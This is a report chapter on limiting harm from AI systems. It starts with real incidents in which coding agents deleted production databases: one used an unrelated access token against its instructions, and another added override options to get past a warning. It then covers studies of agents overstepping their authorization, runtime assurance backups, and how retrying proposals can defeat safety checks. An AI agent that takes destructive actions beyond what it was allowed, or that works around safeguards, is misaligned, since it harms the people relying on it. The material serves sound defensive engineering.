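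An incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental firms, shows what can happen without these limits. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day. Crane was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

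To do this, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domain names, not knowing that it gave control over the whole account. The agent sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, which lets programs send commands, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database. According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

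The agent's instructions prohibited running destructive commands unless asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. A language model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one fits the facts. If it is true, the deletion was the kind of mistake this report covers.

Crane had complained that Railway offered no limited tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that it did offer tokens for a single project, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to pick. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent had used an older API route that lacked this delay. Railway has since added it there. Either a limited token or the delay would probably have saved the database,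 but neither covered the route that the agent took.

News reports disagree about how much data PocketOS lost. Before the recovery, Crane wrote that three months of reservations were gone because the newest backup he could reach was three months old, and Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, described the loss as permanent. But Railway also kept disaster copies at another site, and it restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive and Crane making contact. Both men confirmed this, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) called the recovery apparently complete. The later reports are more credible, because Crane would have had good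 reason to complain if any data were still missing.

In an earlier case in 2026, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, an agent wiped two and a half years of a developer's records along with the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore them in about a day. Both owners got their data back because the hosting company could recover what they could not. A customer can avoid relying on luck by keeping a copy under a separate account and regularly testing that it can be restored.

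### How often agents overstep

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how agents behave when an instruction leaves something out. They wrote 2,208 instructions for routine jobs, such as deleting old files or rolling back a release, and varied how clearly each one named the action and its target. They gave the instructions to five combinations of model and coding tool, with nobody approving the commands. A script compared the state of the system before and after each run. In 27% to 46% of runs, the agent touched something it should have left alone or did more than the job required. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share was 56% to 68%.

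Vague targets hurt performance the most. When the instruction named its target exactly, 68% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 9% when the target was vaguest. Agents acted about as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

Ji and colleagues made the instructions vague on purpose and tested fairly modest models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4, so these rates do not predict accidents in ordinary use. They do suggest that an operator should not count on an agent to be more careful when more is at risk. An operator also should not assume that an agent will pass uncertain cases to a person, as the X-ray software does, since DeepSeek-v4 asked the user a question in under 2% of runs and Haiku 4.5 in about 40%.

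The software around a model also strongly affects how often it oversteps. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran four coding tools on 500 harmless tasks and counted actions the user had not authorised, such as deleting the only copy of a password file during a tidy-up. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The three more permissive tools overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% in one tool to 27.7% in another. Part of the gap may be because a tool that pauses also does less unattended.

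Better models have not ended such accidents. In July 2026 an agent running the newer Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database behind a developer's personal website. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the agent was repairing the database's structure with Prisma, a tool that uses a disposable "shadow" database for its calculations. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address in place of the shadow database's, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that backups saved only part of the data, though the developer could recover or rebuild most of it.

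The story rests on the developer's own Reddit post, but the mechanism is well established. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for the company that makes Prisma, discusses the case and explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Madden also explains that warnings fail because the error message that stops an automated command usually names the option that overrides it, so the agent adds that option and tries again. Prisma's new version has no shadow database and no command to reset the database. Madden has a product to sell, but an agent cannot misuse a command that does not exist, which is the same principle as withholding launch codes.

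### Open routes, drift and small harms that add up

Madden concedes that no tool can stop an agent that holds the database's password from connecting directly and running any command. An operator's written permissions cover only the intended routes, but the agent can use anything its machine can reach, including forgotten tokens in old files. Before starting an agent, an operator can search the machine for credentials and test what each one allows, which would have exposed Crane's stored token. The results of that search can go out of date, so the system that receives the commands should also enforce the limits on every route into it.

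The conditions a system operates in can also change after it is deployed. The token at PocketOS was safe enough while only people used it to manage domain names, but became dangerous when an agent could read the file containing it. Nash and colleagues point out that X-ray software can become less accurate as patients, scanners and reporting standards change, even if nobody decides to use it differently. Credentials that expire after a few weeks and approvals that lapse unless someone repeats the tests would at least force a new decision about whether to continue.

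Limiting the size of each action does not limit the total harm from many actions. Suppose an agent may refund a customer up to $50 without approval. One wrong refund is trivial, but one every second for an hour comes to $180,000. Deleting a single file is usually a small harm, but Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Operators can also cap the total, for example by requiring a person to review the agent's actions after 100 refunds or deletions in a day before it can continue.

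A cap on harm works only if somebody can count the harm as it happens. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, and argues that it could still go badly wrong if people did not understand the steps. Delay in discovering harm causes a similar problem. If a missed tumour is found three years later, the X-ray software will have cleared another 1.2 million images by then.

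## Handing control to a trusted backup

Capping the harm of each action does not work for a car on a motorway or an aircraft in flight, because a single wrong command can kill. The operator can still lower q, the chance that nothing stops a dangerous mistake, for example by installing a second, simpler controller that takes over whenever a check cannot show that the AI's next command is safe. Severe harm here means a fatal crash or, for a plant such as a data centre, a failure that shuts down the whole site.

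In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, is normally in control. The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to prove correct or test exhaustively, and a monitor continually determines which of the two is in control. The general practice of checking and overriding commands during operation is called runtime assurance. The Boeing 777 has a similar scheme without any AI. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains that the 777's main controller optimises flight over a wide range of conditions, while a secondary one, based on the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

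### One control cycle

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the cycle as an algorithm, which a vehicle's computer repeats many times a second:

1. Sensors report the current state, such as position and speed.
2. The AI proposes a command.
3. The monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict the state that the command would produce by the next cycle.
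4. The monitor checks whether the predicted state is recoverable, meaning that the backup controller could still avoid harm from there. It either looks the state up in a set that engineers calculated in advance or simulates the backup's manoeuvre on the spot.
5. If the predicted state is recoverable, the AI's command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the monitor discards it and sends the backup's command.

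These steps give a short proof of safety. Suppose the vehicle starts in a recoverable state. In each cycle, either the AI's command leads to another recoverable state or the backup acts, and the backup can keep the vehicle in recoverable states from then on. So the vehicle stays in recoverable states whatever the AI proposes. If the sensors and the model are accurate, the backup protects against AI mistakes that its designers didn't anticipate, and engineers can replace the AI without verifying the monitor again.

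The monitor tests whether the system can still recover, because a test for harm would come too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. A car that brakes at a rate b can stop within a distance D only if its speed v satisfies v² ≤ 2bD. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared and is 10 metres from the wall, it can stop in time only at 10 metres a second or less.

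### When a following car has to brake

A car in traffic also has to allow for what the vehicle ahead might do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye, assumes the worst case within stated limits. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes less hard than the car ahead. The smallest gap that still avoids a collision is

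d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap between the cars | to be found |
| v | Speed of the car behind | 30 m/s |
| w | Speed of the car ahead | 30 m/s |
| ρ | Response time before the car behind starts to brake | 0.5 s |
| a | Most that the car behind may accelerate during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Braking that the car behind is sure to achieve | 5 m/s² |
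| B | Hardest braking the car ahead could manage | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before its brakes act, here 15.25 metres. By then it may be moving at 31 metres a second, and it needs another 96.1 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 56.25 metres. The rear car therefore needs 55.1 metres more than the car ahead, and if the gap, d, were exactly that, the cars would stop bumper to bumper. While the gap is larger than d, the AI can drive in any way that never accelerates the car by more than a. When the gap shrinks to d, the backup brakes.

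Suppose the monitor waited until the gap was 45 metres. At that moment nothing would look wrong, since both cars would be travelling at the same speed. But if the car ahead then braked hard, the rear car would hit it at about 10 metres a second, or 36 kilometres an hour.

The distance depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | d |
|---|---|
| None | 55 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 77 m |
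| Worn tyres reduce b to 4 m/s² | 79 m |
| The car ahead hits something and stops dead | 111 m |
| The backup is a person who needs 5 seconds to take over | 279 m |

In the row for a car that stops dead, the rule's assumption about B is false, so a monitor set for 55 metres would not prevent that crash. The last row shows why even an attentive person makes a poor backup controller on a motorway, and people lose attention when they watch a machine for hours.

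Larger margins also have a drawback. At 30 metres a second, 55 metres is a gap of 1.8 seconds, and other drivers will sometimes cut into it, which makes the backup brake. An engineer could reduce d to 36 metres by assuming that cars ahead never brake harder than 6 metres per second squared, but the guarantee would fail whenever one did. The rule also depends on knowing the true gap and speeds, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the perception software that measures them is harder to verify than the controller.

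### Returning control to the AI

Once the backup has acted, the monitor needs a rule for handing control back. The simplest rule is to do it as soon as the danger clears. In the car example, the backup would brake at 55.1 metres, the gap would open slightly, the AI would close it again and the backup would brake again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this kind of rapid switching wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. Alternatively, the backup can keep control until the vehicle meets a separate, stricter condition, such as a gap of 65 metres. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be both safe and stable before control is handed back.

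Some designs go further and wait for a person to reset the computer. This makes sense when the AI itself seems faulty, because it would otherwise repeat the mistake a few seconds later. The backup would catch it each time, but the journey might never end. A log of takeovers is also useful evidence about p, the chance of a dangerous mistake, because it records errors that did no harm. The operator would first have to separate real errors from false alarms.

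### Cooling Google's data centres

Google put a design much like this into service in 2018, when it let an AI system control the cooling in several of its data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how it works. Every five minutes the AI, which runs in the cloud, takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the AI picks the combination that uses the least energy within the safety limits. Google listed eight safety mechanisms:

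| Stage | Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing settings | Uncertainty estimation | Discards settings in which the AI has low confidence |
| Choosing settings | Two-layer verification | Checks settings against the operators' limits in the cloud, then against separate limits at the site |
| Running | Continuous monitoring | Watches for any breach of the limits |
| Running | Constant communication | Keeps the AI in the cloud in contact with the plant |
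| After a breach | Automatic failover | Puts the plant into a neutral state |
| After a breach | Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during the failover |
| Leaving AI control | Rules and heuristics | Run the plant as ordinary automation would |
| Any time | Human override | Takes precedence over anything the AI does |

The site's own control system is the monitor, and the ordinary rules are the backup. The failover starts after a breach, so the limits have to leave enough margin for the plant to recover. If a bad setting warmed a hall by half a degree a minute and the ordinary rules needed four minutes to reverse it, the limit would have to be at least two degrees below the temperature that damages servers.

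When the AI first took control, cooling used 12% less energy per unit of cooling. Over nine months the saving grew to about 30%, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. An earlier version, which only advised the staff, had saved around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The two figures may not measure the same thing, but Gamble and Gao say they confined the autonomous system to a narrower range of settings for safety, which reduced the energy savings somewhat. They report that it ran safely but don't say how often the failover had to act.

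DeepMind and Google later tested AI control of cooling at two commercial facilities with a building-management company, and in 2022 they reported savings of about 9% and 13%. Cooling suits this kind of control because temperatures change over minutes and the rules that previously ran the plant can still take over.

### Keeping fighter jets off the ground

A backup has far less time to act when an aircraft is close to the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe the incident because Auto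 GCAS is a form of runtime assurance in which the backup takes over from a human instead of an AI.

The system compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. If that path, plus a safety buffer, meets the ground, the system takes control and flies one fixed manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and then pulling up at five times the force of gravity. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, and reports that more than 600 of the US Air Force's F-16s carry it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, possibly because it is older. Both organisations helped build the system. Some of those pilots might have recovered without help, although an unconscious pilot has little chance of doing so.

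Pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them. One told researchers that a single false activation would probably be enough. The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study of how late the system could act, pilots dived at the ground at different angles and speeds, pulled up when they felt they had to, and then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From the results, the developers decided to count an activation as a nuisance if it came more than 1.5 seconds before the moment when the recovery manoeuvre would just scrape the ground. An aircraft flying at 400 knots covers about 310 metres in that time.

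Several other features keep unwanted activations rare. Auto GCAS stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, at speeds too low for the manoeuvre, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a manoeuvre, choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. Each exception leaves a gap in the protection. For example, the system cannot prevent a crash on landing. Before the system entered service, the test team flew 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

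The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the accidents in which an F-16 pilot dies by flying a working aircraft into the ground. That would make q about 1 in 50 for this kind of mistake, which is a good result for trained pilots, who seldom make it. Suppose a human pilot gets into such a dive once in 100,000 flights, and an AI pilot once in 1,000. With the same backup, the human would crash once in 5 million flights and the AI once in 50,000. The AI could also come to depend on the backup if its developers trained it with the backup on, because it would not be penalized for flying close to the limit. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller but cannot replace that confidence.

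### Runtime assurance around learned pilots

The US Air Force has begun to fly AI pilots, mostly on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that it uses for experiments. The most detailed evidence about a runtime check on that aircraft comes from September 2024, although a human pilot was flying. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested software that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup instead of switching abruptly between them:

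command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the margin by which the aircraft would stay within its limits if the backup took over now, and β sets how sharply the backup's share of control rises as h shrinks. The backup has 5% of the control when βh is 3 and full control when h falls to zero. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its altitude.

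In 14 tests over five flights, pilots deliberately tried to break the limits, for example by climbing through a ceiling of 22,700 feet. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 as successes. But when a pilot pulled hard on the stick, the load on the aircraft slightly exceeded its limit of four times the force of gravity. The overshoot was harmless, but the simplified model behind the software had predicted none. A proof of safety applies to the model, so engineers have to add a margin for the ways the real aircraft differs from it.

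Tests with AI pilots have been more cautious. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a neural network flew a detailed model of the X-62A towards another aircraft, and a runtime check had to steer it clear. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a possible flight test in which a neural network would join a formation. The planners would first test the runtime check with a scripted controller, fly only in clear weather, stay at altitudes that ruled out hitting the ground, and keep a safety pilot ready to take over.

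In April 2026 an AI agent flew the X-62A in 27 intercepts of a live target over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). A second programme that month tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that the X-62A always carries a safety pilot on test flights. Lockheed Martin's announcement does not give the number of times the pilot or the safety rules intervened, which would be better evidence for assurance than the number of intercepts.

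The Air Force is now collecting more data in a separate programme, whose flights had begun by July, according to Stassis (2026) in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*. The programme uses six F-16s, whose autonomy software runs on top of unchanged flight electronics, according to Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026). A human pilot commands the takeoff and can override the AI at any time. This setup keeps certification short because the Air Force already trusts the unchanged parts.

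### Finding a safe fallback

A backup controller needs a safe state to put the system in. A car can usually stop, a small helicopter drone can hover or land, an aeroplane can circle at a safe height, and a spacecraft can move to an orbit that stays clear of other objects. The aeroplane will eventually run out of fuel, so a backup for an airliner with no pilot aboard would also have to find a runway and land, which makes it much more complicated and harder to verify. Stopping a car can also be unsafe, for instance on a level crossing. Shutting down a power grid causes a blackout, which is the harm the operator wants to prevent.

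Sometimes no simple controller can find a way to safety. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) drop the requirement to verify the backup in advance, so it can be as complex as its designers like. Instead, the monitor checks that each complete plan the backup proposes is safe throughout and ends somewhere safe. If a new plan fails the check, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

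Two dangers can also require opposite responses. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. A system with a separate backup for each danger might avoid the ground first and cross the boundary, which may or may not be acceptable. One backup that handles both could find a better path, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

The backup protects only what its designers specified. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested simulated cars whose high-level commands were sometimes faulty, and found that safety checks on their movements were not enough to keep the mission correct. A car can avoid every collision and still take its passenger to the wrong hospital. This matters more as developers build vehicles around large general-purpose models, which can misunderstand instructions as well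 as misjudge distances. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for such vehicles, but would also keep the general-purpose model from controlling them directly.

This approach works only if the monitor and the backup are running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in a shared operating system can crash both, leaving the vehicle unprotected. Separate hardware reduces that risk, as do regular signals confirming that each part is still running. The monitor should also reject implausible readings, since a failed navigation sensor could otherwise cause a system like Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Each extra part adds cost and can itself fail or be attacked, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance wherever a simple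 controller could do the whole job.

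## Calculating which actions are safe

Before a backup controller can take over, a safety check has to determine that the AI's command is unsafe. For one car following another, a formula for the smallest safe gap is enough. Robots, chemical plants and power grids need more general methods, and engineers mostly use shields, control barrier functions and predictive filters. Each method uses a model of the system to work out where a command could lead, and is designed to interfere with the AI as little as possible. Severe harm here means harm such as a toxic spill from an overfilled tank, a regional blackout or a series of lethal radiation overdoses.

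### Shields

A shield suits a system that acts in steps and has a limited number of possible states. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) treats the problem as a game between a controller, which chooses an action, and its environment, which chooses among the possible results. The calculation works backwards from the unsafe states, first ruling out every action that could lead directly to one. If this leaves a state with no permitted action, safety can't be guaranteed from there, so the calculation counts that state as unsafe too and rules out the actions that could lead to it. This repeats until nothing changes. A system that starts in one of the remaining states and takes only permitted actions stays safe whatever the environment does. The shield forbids only the actions that would make this impossible to guarantee.

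A car's position alone does not show whether it can still stop, so a shield for a car also needs its earlier positions to calculate speed and acceleration. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield has to keep the last two positions to enforce a limit on acceleration, and the last three for a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. On a road with 100 possible positions, that makes 10,000 combinations of positions for acceleration and a million for jerk. The computation a shield needs therefore grows quickly as systems get more complicated.

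Guarding against everything the environment could do may also leave the system unable to move, since most actions carry some tiny risk. Other shields therefore set a limit on probability. For each state s′, engineers calculate r(s′), the lowest possible chance of ever reaching an unsafe state if the system acts as cautiously as it can from then on. The risk of taking action a in state s is the average of r over the states it could lead to:

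risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × r(s′)

The shield permits the action if this risk is below the limit. Suppose a warehouse robot is at the edge of a loading dock. If it turns away, it has a 0.1% chance of slipping over the edge, and otherwise it is safe. If it keeps driving along the edge, it has a 1% chance of falling at once, and it still has to turn away later. The total risk of continuing along the edge is 1% plus 99% of 0.1%, or about 1.1%. With a limit of 0.5%, the shield lets the robot come to the edge but makes it turn away immediately.

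Because the limit applies to each decision, the total risk can grow far beyond it. A robot that visits the edge a thousand times, with a 0.1% chance of falling each time, has a 63% chance of falling at least once. To limit the total, an operator has to set a risk budget for the whole period and tighten the limit on each decision as the robot uses up the budget.

### Control barrier functions

Liquid levels, temperatures and speeds change continuously, and for these engineers often use a control barrier function. They choose a function h of the system's state that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter then permits a command only if

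dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a constant that sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. The smaller h gets, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it must not shrink.

Suppose a tank with a 10 m limit is filled to 8 m, so the remaining space h is 2 m. If α is 0.5 per minute, h may shrink by at most αh = 0.5 × 2 = 1 m per minute, so the level may rise by at most 1 m per minute.

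| Level | h | Fastest permitted rise |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 2 m | 1 m per minute |
| 9 m | 1 m | 0.5 m per minute |
| 9.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 m per minute |
| 9.9 m | 0.1 m | 0.05 m per minute |
| 10 m | 0 | none |

An AI that always filled the tank as fast as the filter allowed would reach 9.26 m after two minutes and 9.99 m after ten, but never 10 m.

If the AI commands a rise of 0.6 m per minute when the level is 8 m, the filter passes the command unchanged. If the command is too high, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that meets the condition, as Or (2026) explains in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review of safety checks for robots and vehicles. Suppose two pumps feed the tank, and the AI commands one to add 1.2 m per minute and the other 0.8. The total of 2 m per minute is twice the limit, and the nearest permitted pair is 0.7 and 0.3. The AI still controls the tank, but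 the level rises more slowly than it commanded.

Choosing h is the hard part. For a car approaching a wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus the car's braking distance. When that falls to zero, the condition requires full braking, which the car can do. The distance to the wall alone doesn't work, because brakes can't change the car's speed instantly, so a fast car near the wall might have no permitted command. For a walking robot or a chemical reactor, there may be no simple formula for h.

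### Predictive filters

A predictive filter checks commands by simulation, so it does not need a formula for h. In every cycle it simulates the AI's proposed command and searches for a series of further commands that would keep the system within its limits and leave it in a state where it can safely stay. If the search succeeds, the filter lets the command through and stores the series as an emergency plan. If the search fails, the filter adjusts the command or carries out the last plan it stored.

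This lets the filter account for future conditions. Suppose the tank is again filled to 8 m, its drain can lower the level by 0.2 m a minute, and a storm due in ten minutes will pour in 0.5 m a minute for twelve minutes. The AI's command would raise the level by 0.6 m in the next minute. The barrier condition above would allow this, but no later command could then prevent an overflow. The level would reach 8.6 m, nine minutes of draining would lower it to 6.8 m, and the storm would add a net 3.6 m, bringing it to 10.4 m. The filter would instead cut the rise to 0.2 m, which keeps the tank just within its limit.

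A filter that looked only ten minutes ahead would have let the original command through. Looking further ahead takes more computing, and the filter has to finish its search before the next command is due. A shield only looks up an answer that engineers calculated beforehand, so it can be much faster.

### Checking an answer instead of finding it

Engineers who can build a model good enough to check the AI may still need the AI, because finding a good action can mean searching through an enormous number of possibilities, while checking one may take a single run of the model.

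Radiotherapy is a clear example. In a common form of treatment, the machine circles the patient while 120 metal leaves slide in and out to shape the beam. A plan sets the position of each leaf at around 180 points on the circle, for a total of more than 20,000 settings. Planning software, including AI, has to choose settings that give the tumour its full dose and the organs around it as little as possible. The check uses physics to calculate, from those settings and the patient's scan, how much radiation reaches each point in the body. Hospitals already recalculate plans with code written independently of the planning software. If the prescription allows at most 45 units of dose to the spinal cord and the second program calculates 52, staff can hold back the treatment until a physicist has explained the difference.

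The check has to come before the first treatment. In 2005 a New York hospital irradiated a patient three times with the leaves wide open, because the planning software had crashed before saving their positions. Staff found the error only when they ran a test afterwards. Recalculation also can't catch a mistake in the tumour outline, because both programs start from the same outline. If an AI has drawn it around the wrong tissue, the two results will match even though the treatment is wrong.

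For a power grid, the equivalent check is a power-flow simulation, which calculates how much power each line will carry. Suppose three identical lines, each with a capacity of 500 megawatts, deliver 900 megawatts to a city. An AI proposes to switch one off for repairs. The simulation shows that the other two would carry 450 megawatts each, which is within their limits. But grid operators also want the network to survive the loss of any one component, so they run the simulation again with another line missing. The last line would have to carry all 900 megawatts. Its protective relay would disconnect it and the city would lose power, so the AI's proposal fails the check.

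On a power grid with 10,000 lines, testing the failure of each line on its own takes 10,000 simulations, which is easy for a computer. Testing every pair of failures takes about 50 million, so operators usually test only selected pairs. This is a weakness if many copies of one AI make the same error at once, because several lines could then fail together.

An AI can also supply evidence for its own answer. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, proposes having AI systems do the hard work of searching for a certificate. A certificate is a compact mathematical object, such as a barrier function, that proves a safety property. A small trusted program would then check the certificate, which takes far less computation than finding it. If the AI made a mistake in its search, the check would fail and nobody would use the result.

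### What the guarantee assumes

All these checks guarantee safety only if the specification is right, the model is accurate, the check has accurate information about the current state, and there is time to react. Any of these conditions can fail even when the mathematics is correct.

A specification that mentions only the level of a tank would let the AI fill it with the wrong chemical. People write specifications, and the calculation will not reveal what they forgot to include.

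The model used to check an action may be wrong because it lacks the same information that the AI lacks. In Shah and colleagues' example of a mistake, an AI overloads a power line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. The action would probably have passed a power-flow check if nobody had lowered the line's capacity in the check's database. A check adds most when it uses a source of information that the AI doesn't, such as a temperature sensor on the line.

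Engineers use models learned from data where they cannot write down the physics. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, notes that errors can build up over a long prediction and that planners can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A planner that compares a thousand actions picks the one that looks best, and that action may look best only because the model is wrong about it.

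One response is to use a learned model to help choose actions, but not to decide which ones are safe. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a learned model to rank a robot's candidate movements by expected progress and risk, while a fixed check of the robot's geometry and braking determines which ones it can carry out. In simulation, the learned model failed to predict 14% of collisions, so it would have been a poor safeguard by itself. Adding it to the fixed check raised the task success rate by 7 percentage points. The fixed check also relies on assumptions, and the paper's guarantee excludes unexpected loads, sensor blind spots and soft obstacles.

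Even a perfect model can fail when the current state is uncertain. In Or's example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres a second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a margin. If a pallet blocks the robot's view and it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the check should refuse the movement. But if the robot's map is out of date and shows an empty aisle, the check will pass the movement and the robot will drive into whatever is there. Or's term for this is a silent failure, because nothing in the software appears to have gone wrong.

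The barrier condition for the tank assumes that the filter updates the command continuously. If the filter updates it only every three minutes, the permitted rise of 1 m per minute takes the level from 8 m to 11 m before the next update. To prevent this, engineers have to run the filter more often or choose a smaller α.

### When an AI can keep trying

Many AI systems propose several actions, or try again after a refusal, until one passes a check. Wan, Xie and colleagues showed in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (September 2026) that this can defeat a common kind of check that tests each proposal separately and has a known error rate for a single test.

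Suppose noisy sensors cause the check to pass a dangerous action 5% of the time, and the situation is so bad that everything the AI proposes is dangerous. The chance that at least one of k proposals gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If a safety check has a 5% chance of error on each proposed action, the chance of at least one error is 40% over ten proposals and 92% over fifty, even if the AI isn't trying to beat the check. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If a single bad sensor reading causes all of them, the chance over ten proposals stays at 5%, and if they never coincide, it rises to 50%. An operator who knows only the 5% figure therefore cannot tell how risky the whole system is.

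The solution is to certify a whole set of actions at once. The check calculates which actions it can permit without relying on anything the AI says about them, and the error rate becomes the chance that the set contains at least one dangerous action. The AI can then search the set for any length of time. If it proposes an action outside the set, the backup takes over. Wan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over all possible AIs, the chance of carrying out a dangerous action equals the chance that the set contains one. An action counts as dangerous here if the model cannot be used to show that it is recoverable, so some of these actions would turn out to be harmless.

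Shields and barrier functions already work this way when they have the true state. The tank's limit of 1 m per minute stays the same however many times the AI proposes exceeding it. The checks at risk are those that judge sampled actions one at a time, for instance with a neural network or a batch of random simulations.

When the sensors leave some doubt about the state, the check should permit only actions that are safe in every state the sensors cannot rule out. If the tank's gauge reads 8 m and could be wrong by half a metre, the filter should assume 8.5 m, which lowers the permitted rise to 0.75 m per minute. If the calculation itself involves no chance, the total risk of breaking the specification is at most

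Γ + η

Γ is the chance that the true state falls outside the estimated range at any point during the operation, and η is the chance that the engineers' analysis of the system and its backup fails to hold. Neither depends on the AI, so engineers can replace the AI without redoing the safety argument, as with Simplex. This only works if the AI can't reach the controls without passing the check, for example by reporting high confidence.

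Keeping Γ small is hard because chances of error add up over time and across measurements. An estimate with a one-in-a-million chance of error each second could have up to an 8.6% chance of being wrong at some point in a day. If thirteen measurements each have a range that is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all thirteen ranges are right only about half the time.

Some doubts cannot be removed while the system is running. Suppose a damaged power line and a healthy one look almost the same to the sensors, and heavy loading is safe only on the healthy one. Wan and colleagues prove that for any check

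a + b + δ ≥ 1

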